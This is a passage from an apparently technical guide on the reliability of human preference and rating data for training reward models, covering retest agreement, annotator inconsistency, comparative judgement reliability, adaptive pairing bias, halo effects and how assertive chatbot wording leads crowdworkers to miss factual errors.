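| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.85 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.80 |

The implied values of p are rough. All 75 first answers favoured one of the replies, so a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change. If 8 of the 24 changes were to "about the same", agreement on the other pairs would be 51 out of 67, or 76%, and p would be 0.86.

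The sample is also small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, which corresponds to a p between 0.69 and 0.88. Under Thurstone's account, strong preferences should be more consistent than slight ones. They were in this sample, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about 17% of the time.

The retest measured overall preference, because the instructions told participants to judge only by which reply they would prefer to receive. Participants' consistency on a single attribute could be higher or lower, as with agreement between annotators.

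The paper also uses the retest as a benchmark for its reward model, which predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, close to the 73.9% agreement. A model could score higher than 73.9%, because that figure measures how well one noisy answer predicts another. If the formula's assumptions hold, a model that always predicted the person's usual answer would be right about 85% of the time.

Developers can run the same check by mixing repeats into their annotators' normal work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving at least 20 items between an example and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That is enough to tell someone who guesses from someone with a p of 0.95, who would match on about 18 of 20 repeated comparisons. Finer distinctions need more repeats. For example, an annotator with a p of 0.8 would match on 13 or 14 of 20, but a guesser matches on at least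 13 about 13% of the time. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example of a five-annotator project, repeating 5% of the work gives 100 repeats per person and adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Answers without a settled view

A retest shows that answers change but not why. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response, each of which calls for a different remedy:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter. They recommend excluding it or giving it less weight.
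- A *constructed preference* is one that the person puts together on the spot, so it depends on what the question brings to mind. Better questions may help.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the process, such as a misread task. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the person really values, though it may not have settled yet. It is suitable for training.

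Research on non-attitudes and constructed preferences began decades before RLHF. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Later experiments found that people may choose A over B but rate B higher, and that describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different decisions.

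To look for these types in AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100 for how much they like them. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then paired prompts whose replies the same person had scored and whose similarity was at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, and 136 of the 683 pairs were inconsistent.

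This 20% is a poor estimate of how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. In the rest, the annotator scored two different replies and had good reason to score them differently. A robustness check in the same paper, on a much larger pool, gives a rate of about 55%. That rate is nearly the same whether the prompts are identical or only loosely similar, which suggests that it mostly reflects something other than people rejudging the same thing.

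The 15-point criterion can also count ordinary noise as inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of a person's score changes, and they describe a difference that large as more than ordinary noise. But if the changes follow a bell curve, about a third of them exceed one standard deviation through noise alone.

The cleanest cases are the 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model that wrote it were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Because the researchers picked these cases from the pairs they had already classed as inconsistent, the cases don't show how often people rescore an identical reply differently. They do show what the changes look like:

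| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in answer to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

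Some of the labels are easy to explain. A neutral reply about Kanye West can seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. Similarly, a user who asked for a story about chicken and dumplings got advice on writing a cookbook, which the annotator scored at 100 and then at 50. The score of 47 for a reply that only repeats the question suggests that the annotator hadn't read it. But an accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache (a container hidden for other people to find) scored 89 and 15, and the researchers couldn't think of a preference that would explain the difference.

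Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are interpretations of the content. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Because they used the content to decide the type, the close match between the two, which they take as support for their scheme, was largely guaranteed.

The scores for the greeting have another possible explanation. The reply has no faults but is nothing special, and it's unclear whether that deserves 50 or 100 on a scale out of 100. The annotator might give it a different number each time and still always rank it above a rude greeting.

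In a pairwise comparison, someone with no view would choose each reply half the time (p = 0.5), unless they have a habit, such as choosing the reply on the left, that makes their answers look stable. For a constructed preference, p can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. If an annotator sees the neutral reply as balanced 70% of the time and as evasive the rest, and chooses on that basis, they will give the same answer twice 58% of the time. A careless annotator with a settled view could produce the same figure. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an answer someone gives 75% of the time can be a weak preference worth training on.

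They also consider the objection that most of these changes are due to inattention, and reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Another objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the noise. This seems largely right for non-attitudes, since a model with a separate noise level for each pair would learn little from pairs on which everyone guesses. It wouldn't help with wording that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, because the model would treat the shift as part of the preference.

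### Unstable numbers and unstable order

PRISM scores measure overall liking, whereas *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of a single attribute, harmfulness. Its 100 participants rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer them helpfully. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about child trafficking marked the top.

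Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. One researcher judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. For these three, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

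However, the two reactor prompts may not be equivalent. On average, people rated the first at 80 and the second at 65, so many of them seem to have noticed a difference that the researcher had dismissed. A pair of questions about finding security flaws in an app is better evidence of inconsistency, because the average ratings were almost the same (48 and 49), yet 22% of people rated the two versions more than 30 points apart.

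Rewording the instructions may matter less than rewording the examples. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.80 for the agreement of 10 annotators under reworded instructions. Kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance. The paper also cites an experiment in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators confirmed that the task was the same.

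An annotator's ratings can change a lot without changing the order. If the ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, two prompts that are really 40 points apart will swap places 0.2% of the time, while two that are 10 points apart will swap 24% of the time.

The other four PluriHarms pairs test order directly, because the researcher expected one prompt in each pair to be the more harmful. Of the 392 observations, 31 (7.9%) went the wrong way by more than 15 points. Another 106 (27.0%) went the right way by more than 15 points, and in the remaining 65.1% the two ratings were within 15 points of each other. (The paper defines this middle group in two incompatible ways. This is the appendix's definition, which is the one that fits the average ratings.)

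Clear reversals were uncommon, mainly because most people rated the two prompts about the same. Among the 137 observations with a clear difference, 23% were in the unexpected direction. Some of these may not be errors. In one pair, both prompts asked about household objects and self-injury, and the researcher expected lower ratings for the version that mentioned wanting to avoid the risks. An annotator could reasonably take that remark as a sign that the user was in danger. Since each person rated each prompt only once, an unexpected order may also reflect a stable opinion.

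### Whether steadier annotators are stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that people who rate harm more consistently give higher ratings. They split the PluriHarms annotators in half by an *inconsistency ratio*, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13 points higher on average. Across annotators, this ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with the average rating. They conclude that unstable judgments bias the data towards leniency.

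The ratio is the variance of one person's ratings of all the prompts on a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, divided by the variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 is supposed to indicate a stable view of the theme, but it doesn't compare repeated answers to the same prompt.

However, prompts on the same theme differ in harmfulness by design. For PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and chose 150 prompts from across the range. An annotator who rates every prompt about guns at 90 gets a lower ratio than one who distinguishes a question about background checks from a request for a smuggling guide, although the second annotator is more useful for ordering prompts by harm. The first annotator also has a higher average rating, which could produce the reported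 correlation even if both annotators were equally stable.

The top of the scale could have a similar effect, because strict annotators run out of room. In this invented example, two annotators have the same order in mind, but the strict one finds every prompt 40 points more harmful and can't go above 100:

| | Lenient annotator | Strict annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on a serious theme | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 |
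| Ratings on a mild theme | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| Ratio for the serious theme | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Ratio for the mild theme | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Average ratio | 0.38 | 0.35 |

On the serious theme, the strict annotator looks more than twice as consistent, only because of the ceiling. On the mild theme the effect is reversed, because the ceiling also lowers the variance of the random sets. The averages are almost equal, so a ceiling could explain much of the finding only if most themes were serious. That is possible, because the analysis left out themes with fewer than five prompts, and harmless prompts may not have fitted any theme. A floor at 0 would also make very lenient annotators look consistent.

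The published results don't show how much the ceiling contributes, or establish that steadier people are stricter. A test would need repeated ratings of the same prompts, and the prompts should lie well away from both ends of the scale, because someone whose impression varies a lot may still answer 100 both times for a prompt near the top.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated groups of five annotators voting on whether each of 150 prompts was harmful. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts (about 11%) when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half did. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changes 18.6% of verdicts, but that figure appears to be the sum of both groups of changes. If the ratio partly measures strictness, some of the changes from filtering come from removing lenient people rather than inconsistent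 ones.

### Steadier with themselves than with each other

Comparing how closely people agree with themselves and with others requires the same measure for both. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of translation quality, uses the average absolute difference between two scores. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two ratings were within one point of each other.

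In one study, eight people rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale. They first rated overall similarity and, a day later, rated similarity in meaning and in form (layout, wording and style) separately. In each round, every person saw three of their pairs again at least 12 items later, with the two responses on swapped sides. That gave 24 repeats for each type of similarity.

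| Similarity | Same person, identical rating | Same person, within one point | Two people, within one point | Alpha between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.61 |

Nobody changed a rating by more than one point, although two people's ratings differed by more than that in 16% to 22% of comparisons. If repeat ratings had differed by more than one point as often as two people's ratings did, the chance of seeing no such change in 24 repeats would be below 2% for each type of similarity. The counts of 16, 18 and 19 out of 24 are too close to show which type people rated most consistently.

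Annotators can therefore disagree with one another without guessing. When rating meaning, people largely reproduced their own ratings, but the alpha between people was only 0.33. They may have used the scale differently or had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. Collecting more ratings from one person would not reveal either problem.

People completed both rounds in a single sitting of about an hour, so some may have remembered their first rating. The results show that people's judgments of one attribute can have little noise over a short time, but not that they would be the same three days later. One-point changes can also reverse the order of two pairs of responses, as when someone rates them 3 and 4 in the first round and 4 and 3 in the second.

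## How many judgments a dependable order needs, and in which format

If each annotator picks the more polite of two replies 80% of the time, a developer can get a better answer by taking a majority vote of several annotators. A majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Five annotators give 94.2%, and seven give 96.7%.

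Adding annotators helps much less on close pairs. If each annotator is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of five 68.3%. Reaching 90% takes about 40 annotators.

### When more annotators don't help

These figures assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. Imagine instead that they are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the pairs. On the remaining fifth, the ruder reply contains more useful advice, and 60% of annotators choose it for that reason. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority does much worse:

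| Annotators per pair | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared bias on a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80.4% |

With 101 annotators, the majority is nearly always right on the ordinary pairs, but nearly always wrong on the pairs where most annotators share a bias. A second panel of 101 people with the same bias would agree with the first on almost every pair, so comparing the panels wouldn't reveal these errors.

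Keeping only the annotators who agree doesn't solve it either. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge which of two chatbot replies was better overall, and by how much. They kept the three most similar answers for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart. This filtering raised agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.843, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more.

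The procedure itself produces part of that rise. If five people with no preference each toss a coin to choose between "reply 1 is slightly better" and "reply 2 is slightly better", at least three of them must give the same answer, so the three most similar answers will agree perfectly.

### Pooling comparisons of different pairs

Asking five people about every pair soon becomes expensive. A hundred replies make 4,950 pairs, which would need 24,750 judgments. Examiners avoid this with *comparative judgement*, in which each assessor compares a small sample of pairs and most pairs are never seen by any assessor. A Bradley–Terry model then combines all the choices into one score per essay.

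*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes an early large trial with 357 portfolios of school design work. The 28 judges each made about 120 comparisons. Together, these covered less than 6% of the possible pairs, but each portfolio appeared in about 19 comparisons. Kimbell credits the psychometrician Alastair Pollitt with the main argument for the method, that a judge's strictness cancels out when the same person judges both pieces of work.

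Education provides the largest body of evidence on pooled orders, but most of it concerns broad qualities, such as how well argued an essay is. These are closer to overall quality than to a narrow attribute.

**Scale separation reliability** is the usual measure of how dependable the resulting scores are:

(observed variance − error variance) / observed variance

The observed variance is the variance of the fitted scores, and the error variance is the average of their squared standard errors. If the scores have a variance of 2.0 and the average squared standard error is 0.4, the reliability is 0.80. Under the model, 80% of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between the essays.

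A rough calculation shows what this implies for the number of comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, a comparison that one essay wins with probability p carries p(1 − p) units of information, so the squared standard error of a score is about

1 / (m × average p(1 − p))

where m is the number of comparisons in which the essay appears. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, take 1.59 as a realistic variance for the true scores, based on a set of student essays. If those scores follow a bell curve and the pairs are random, p(1 − p) averages 0.16. Each essay then needs about 9 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and about 35 for 0.90.

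If the true variance is only 0.5, the same calculation gives 23 and 87. The results change because the essays are more alike, not because the assessors are more careless. A coefficient from a varied set of chatbot replies, including insults, is therefore weak evidence of how well the same annotators would order replies that are all fairly polite.

**Split-half reliability** relies less on the model. The analyst randomly divides the assessors into two groups, fits a separate set of scores to each group's choices, and correlates the two sets. The analyst repeats this with many splits and takes the average or median correlation. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Scale Separation Reliability* that the assessors have to be divided rather than the essays, because dividing the essays would break up the pairs that link them.

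Each half contains only half of the judgments, so the correlation between the halves understates the reliability of the full set. A standard correction estimates the full set's reliability as 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the halves. For example, a correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.82. The correction was designed for tests with many questions, so it is only approximate for comparative judgement.

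### Whether the two measures agree

Verhavert and colleagues compared scale separation reliability with split-half reliability in 26 groups of assessors and concluded that the first is a good estimate of the second. However, they counted differences of up to 0.3 as small, so they would have treated values of 0.6 and 0.9 as similar.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated both measures from the original choices in 101 data sets. In the 64 that definitely used no adaptive pairing, the measures had a correlation of 0.86, but their values were far apart. The line that best fits these data gives the following split-half values, to which the last column applies the correction:

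| Scale separation reliability | Predicted split-half reliability | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The customary minimum of 0.70 for scale separation reliability looks too low. In the most extreme data set, judgments from nine novice assessors had a scale separation reliability of 0.76 but a split-half reliability of only 0.26.

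Disagreement between people probably explains part of the gap. The standard errors treat every choice as independent evidence about one shared order, although choices by the same person are related. Crompvoets and colleagues note that scale separation reliability can be too high when assessors have different orders in mind. Split-half reliability is more sensitive to this disagreement because it compares different people. Neither measure detects a bias that everyone shares.

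Kinnear and colleagues recommend raising the minimum for scale separation reliability to 0.80. When they calculated it from half of the assessors, it was above 0.80 in 35 data sets, and the two halves correlated above 0.70 in 32 of those.

### How many comparisons each item needs

Published advice is easy to misread because researchers count comparisons in two ways. Kinnear and colleagues recommend ten comparisons per item, by which they mean 1,000 comparisons for 100 items. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears 20 times. The table counts appearances:

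| Source | Appearances per item | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier meta-analysis of 49 educational assessments | 10–14 | Scale separation reliability of 0.70 |
| The same meta-analysis | 26–37 | Scale separation reliability of 0.90 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | At least 20 | Scale separation reliability of 0.80 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | At least 41 | An accurate estimate of the reliability |

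Kinnear and colleagues describe their advice as more lenient than earlier guidelines, but the number of judgments they recommend falls between the two figures from the earlier meta-analysis, just as their target falls between the two targets used there. The rough calculation above gave 9 and 35, which are also close to the meta-analysis figures.

The figure of 41 appearances concerns how accurately reliability is estimated. In simulated comparisons, Crompvoets and colleagues found that this was the point at which scale separation reliability was rarely more than 0.10 below the true reliability. They based their advice on the most demanding case, with 20 items and a true variance of 0.5. Staying within 0.05 would take 72 appearances. An order can be dependable with fewer than 41, but the developer has less assurance that it is.

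These numbers are averages over very different tasks. In the 64 data sets, the number of appearances explained only 28% of the variation in scale separation reliability. In three taste tests, of coffee, ice cream and pizza, reliability stayed below 0.80 although each sample appeared in more than 100 comparisons. The tasters were stating overall preferences, and people like different foods, so opposing choices pull the pooled win rates towards 50% and the scores closer together. Extra judgments would only have measured this weak consensus more precisely.

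There is less evidence on who should do the judging. In the 49 assessments, experts and students judging their peers were more likely than novices to reach the point where a lot more work would raise reliability only slightly. This doesn't show how many more judgments novices would need to match experts, and Kinnear and colleagues didn't test whether the type of assessor matters.

### Why adaptive pairing inflates reliability

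Pairing essays of similar quality should reduce the number of judgments needed. A comparison between evenly matched essays provides 0.25 units of information, whereas one that the better essay wins 90% of the time provides 0.09. *Adaptive comparative judgement* therefore uses the results so far to choose closely matched pairs. In the version that Kimbell describes, the first four rounds pair essays with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. Later rounds use the fitted scores to find pairs in which one essay has about a two-to-one chance of winning.

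With this process, lucky wins also count as signs of quality. If coin tosses decide every comparison among sixteen equally polite replies, then after four Swiss rounds one reply will have won all four of its comparisons, each against a reply that was also unbeaten until then. The model scores it higher for beating apparently strong opponents, although they were only lucky too. With random pairs, its opponents would have had a mixture of good and bad luck, and the model would place it closer to the others.

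The formula for scale separation reliability doesn't correct for this. The stretched scores raise the observed variance, while the standard errors are calculated as if the pairs were chosen without regard to earlier results. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, report simulations in which completely random choices produced a reliability above 0.8.

Critics objected that simulations might not resemble real assessments, so researchers collected comparisons of 150 essays from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. Eighteen examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, and sixteen others judged random pairs. Each essay appeared about 14 times in the adaptive study and 13 in the random one. The reported reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random pairs.

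Correcting for the stretched scale lowered the adaptive figure to 0.84. That is still higher than 0.72, so adaptive pairing may have brought a real gain, though the two studies also used different examiners. The scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with outside measures of the pupils' ability.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed these data to see how much the scores depend on the penalty that keeps them finite:

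| Penalty | Spread of scores, adaptive pairs | Spread of scores, all data combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | 1.52 |
| Most common penalty in the field | 3.76 | 1.45 |
| Penalty based on how evenly matched the pairs are | 1.91 | 1.34 |
| The same penalty, stronger | 1.43 | 1.24 |

The combined data should give a fairly accurate value for the spread, which is the standard deviation of the scores. With adaptive pairs, the distances between essays depended mainly on which penalty the analyst chose. The strongest penalty in the table came closest to the combined data, but it seemed to shrink the scores from random pairs too much.

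Hamilton and Tawn propose simulating the whole procedure many times, including the choice of pairs, to measure the bias and subtract it. This removed most of the bias in their tests. The method requires the exact rule used to choose pairs, which wasn't available for the essays.

Developers who use the current reward model to select the next pairs run the same risk. They can guard against it by setting aside some randomly chosen pairs and checking whether the scores predict people's choices on those pairs as well as they should.

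### When comparing beats rating

A rating of 7 out of 10 carries more information than a judgment that one reply is better than another. Nihar Shah and colleagues, in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, show that comparisons lead to smaller errors only if they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. In their experiments with online workers, comparisons were typically faster and less noisy.

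When replies are close together on the scale, we can calculate how much less noisy comparisons must be to match the accuracy of ratings. Under Thurstone's Case V, let each impression of a reply have variance σ². If every reply appears in m random comparisons, its estimated score has an error variance of about πσ²/m. The same number of judgments would provide m/2 ratings per reply, and their average has an error variance of 2σ²/m. Ratings are therefore more accurate when the noise is equal. Comparisons are more accurate if the standard deviation of an impression is less than 80% (√(2/π)) of its value when people rate replies. If a comparison takes twice as long as a rating, the limit for equal total time drops to 56%.

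Differences in strictness can easily make ratings that much noisier when different people rate different replies. By this calculation, comparisons give a more dependable order than the same number of ratings if differences in strictness account for more than 36% of the variance in rating noise. If every annotator rates every reply, strictness shifts all the averages equally, and this advantage disappears.

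### Comparisons and ratings of the same paintings

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected ratings and pairwise comparisons from the same experts. They used 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts for each category. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same five dimensions, with ties allowed.

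| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between one expert and the group consensus | 0.777–0.923 | 0.714–0.870 |
| Kendall's W, the agreement among all five rankings (1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Krippendorff's alpha on the 612 pairs | 0.373 | 0.309 |
| Total time for all 15 experts | 108 hours | 7 hours |

Comparisons gave the more consistent order, but each expert compared a painting with others about 24 times and normally rated it only once. Judging one pair took about as long as rating one painting, with median times of 21 to 28 seconds for a pair and 12 to 46 seconds for a painting. Several more rounds of ratings might therefore have produced an equally consistent order in much less than the extra 101 hours that the comparisons took.

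The alpha figures are a fairer test of the format because they don't combine many comparisons into a ranking. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's two ratings of a pair into an implied choice, then measured agreement on those choices. Direct comparisons still produced modestly higher agreement, but the experts had already seen every painting by the time they compared them, which may have helped.

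The coarse scale is a more likely cause of the difference than the experts' strictness. An expert who sorts 50 paintings evenly into five categories leaves 225 of the 1,225 pairs tied. Strictness did vary, with the experts' average ratings ranging from 2.30 to 3.65, but it can't explain the difference because the first three measures depend only on the order in which each expert put the paintings.

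The advantage of comparisons was largest for questions about overall quality and artistic conception, and smallest for coloration. If this holds for text, developers may gain more from comparisons when the attribute is vague than when it is narrow and well defined.

### Best–worst choices

Best–worst scaling avoids ties between most items without requiring a separate judgment for each pair. As with the parcel replies, choosing the most and least polite of four replies orders five of the six pairs. For 100 replies, 200 sets of four would order 1,000 pairs (counting repeats), and each reply would be in 20 of them on average, the number Kinnear and colleagues recommend. Annotators would read 800 replies instead of the 2,000 needed to compare 1,000 pairs separately.

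The real saving is smaller because the five orderings from one set are not independent. A single wrong choice of "most polite" can put up to three pairs in the wrong order. A reply's score from counting best and worst choices also depends on which replies it was compared with, so developers need to vary the combinations.

In 2017, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared best–worst scaling with rating scales by asking people to judge how positive or negative English words and phrases are. With the same total number of annotations, best–worst choices gave higher split-half reliability. Sentiment is a single attribute, so judging it is closer to the task of building a reward component than judging overall preference is. But four long chatbot replies take longer to read than four short phrases and may be hard to keep in mind.

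### Training on ratings and comparisons

The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other attributes before comparing the two replies. Of the pairs with equal final helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had a preferred reply. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons can reveal finer differences than ratings.

Chance could also produce many of these preferences. Annotators could not call two acceptable replies equal, and the researchers kept only the three most similar answers for each pair. If annotators without a preference guessed between the two "slightly better" options, the three kept answers would agree on a preference in 25% of pairs with three annotators, 62.5% with four and 100% with five. The second reply won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, which may be because annotators favoured the second position or because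 better models wrote more of the second replies.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each format and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 choices between a better and a worse reply:

| Training data and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |
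| The same, with a final extrapolation step | 94.1% |

The gap between 93.0% and 92.7% is smaller than the chance variation in a test of this size, which is about half a percentage point, so neither format was clearly better for training, provided the model used the strength of the preferences. Using both formats gave the best results, but the gain was only about one point. The ratings and the benchmark both concern broad helpfulness or quality, so the results may not apply to narrower attributes.

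### What ratings add

Comparisons only place examples relative to one another. People can order five insults by politeness as reliably as five courteous replies, but the order doesn't show that the insults are all rude. Two separate sets of comparisons can't be put on the same scale unless some comparisons link them.

Zhao and colleagues used ratings to supply the missing reference points. They chose paintings that the experts had rated similarly as *anchors*, then converted each painting's comparison score q into a value between 1 and 5:

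score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aq + b)))

The constants a and b are fitted so that the anchors' scores are close to their average ratings. Zhao and colleagues calculated q in two ways, with a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and with Elo, the chess system that updates ratings after each game. The final scores from the two methods differed by 0.157 points on average with anchors and 0.282 without them. Some of this closer agreement was inevitable because both methods pulled the anchor paintings towards the same targets.

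Anchors require far fewer judgments than a full set of comparisons, since a few examples can fix the scale. But they have to cover the whole range. If every anchor for politeness were a courteous reply, the formula would have to extrapolate how far below them an insult belongs.

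## Whether people judge the named concept or something else

A ranking can be perfectly repeatable and still be based on the wrong property, like the ranking of the parcel replies by word count. One cause is contamination, in which something other than the concept influences the judgment. Another is differing interpretation, in which each annotator judges only what they think the word means, but annotators understand the word differently.

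### Measuring halo

In *Rater effects*, Eckes (2017) calls similar ratings on conceptually distinct criteria an *illusory halo*. The simplest measure is the correlation between one rater's marks on different criteria. But a high correlation doesn't prove a halo, because the attributes may in fact occur together. People who apologise for a problem often offer to fix it, so ratings of politeness and helpfulness would correlate even if both were perfectly accurate.

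In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three annotators rate each chatbot response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Ratings of correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that because nearly all the responses were coherent, accuracy decided how helpful they were. This is plausible, since a wrong answer rarely helps, but the correlation could also come from a halo effect, in which annotators' overall impression of a response shapes both ratings.

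Comparing correlations within and between people is more informative. Suppose one annotator's politeness ratings correlate at 0.7 with their own helpfulness ratings, but only at 0.4 with another annotator's helpfulness ratings. The replies and attributes are the same in both cases, so real overlap between the attributes can't explain the difference. Some of the first annotator's errors must affect both of their ratings. This comparison would still miss a halo effect that influences everyone equally, because it would raise both correlations.

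The HelpSteer2 figures allow a rough check of this kind. Agreement between two annotators was about 0.79 for both correctness and helpfulness, which implies a reliability of about 0.92 for the average of three annotators. If the errors on the two attributes were independent, the average ratings of the two attributes couldn't have a correlation above 0.92, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. The correlation was 0.94, which suggests that the errors overlap. The overlap need not come from a halo effect, because an annotator who overlooks a factual mistake will rate both attributes too high.

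*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether changing one attribute of a response affects how people rate its other attributes. Annotators saw some responses that a chatbot had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant, but no more likely than others to contain false statements or contradict themselves. Annotators correctly marked them down for relevance and didn't mark them down for repetition or refusal. However, they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

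Hosking and colleagues had told the annotators that a correct but irrelevant response should still pass on factuality, so an explicit instruction did not remove the effect. Some annotators may have misinterpreted "factually incorrect" as "wrong for this request", but this explains the extra self-contradictions less well.

Ratings can still contain information about the named attribute when a general impression affects them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the PRISM data, in which people also rated their chosen replies on seven attributes, including creativity, factuality and safety. Across the 21 chatbots, average ratings on these attributes were strongly correlated. But people who considered an attribute relatively important gave relatively higher overall scores to chatbots that other people had rated highly on that attribute. The average effect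 was 0.93 points, and it disappeared (−0.06) when Chen and colleagues paired each person's priorities with ratings of the wrong attributes. A general impression alone can't explain this, because the wrong attributes would then have produced a similar effect.

### Confident wording and perceived accuracy

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone makes a response seem more accurate. They asked five chatbots for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the chatbots to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, and a baseline group of responses was written without one. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 responses, another rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses were. Since the instructions could change the real number of errors, the researchers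 also checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error.

After excluding refusals, they found these rates of factual errors:

| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two orders are exact opposites. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would conclude that the assertive responses were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. For inconsistency with the request, crowdworkers also marked fewer errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones (2.6% against 8.5%), while the researchers marked more (19.3% against 14.6%).

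The size of the effect is uncertain. Judging by their percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 responses per instruction, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 12.5% and 24.6% about 12% of the time. The growth in the gap between crowdworkers and researchers, from 5 points for cautious responses to 22 for assertive ones, is firmer evidence, at about 2.2 standard errors. The crowd's rates are low partly because Hosking and colleagues used the majority verdict on each response, which discards an error that only one person noticed. This affects every tone, so comparing the gaps across tones is more informative than looking at any one gap.

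Complex language had little effect on the crowdworkers' judgments of accuracy. They found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, so not every change of style makes a response seem more accurate.

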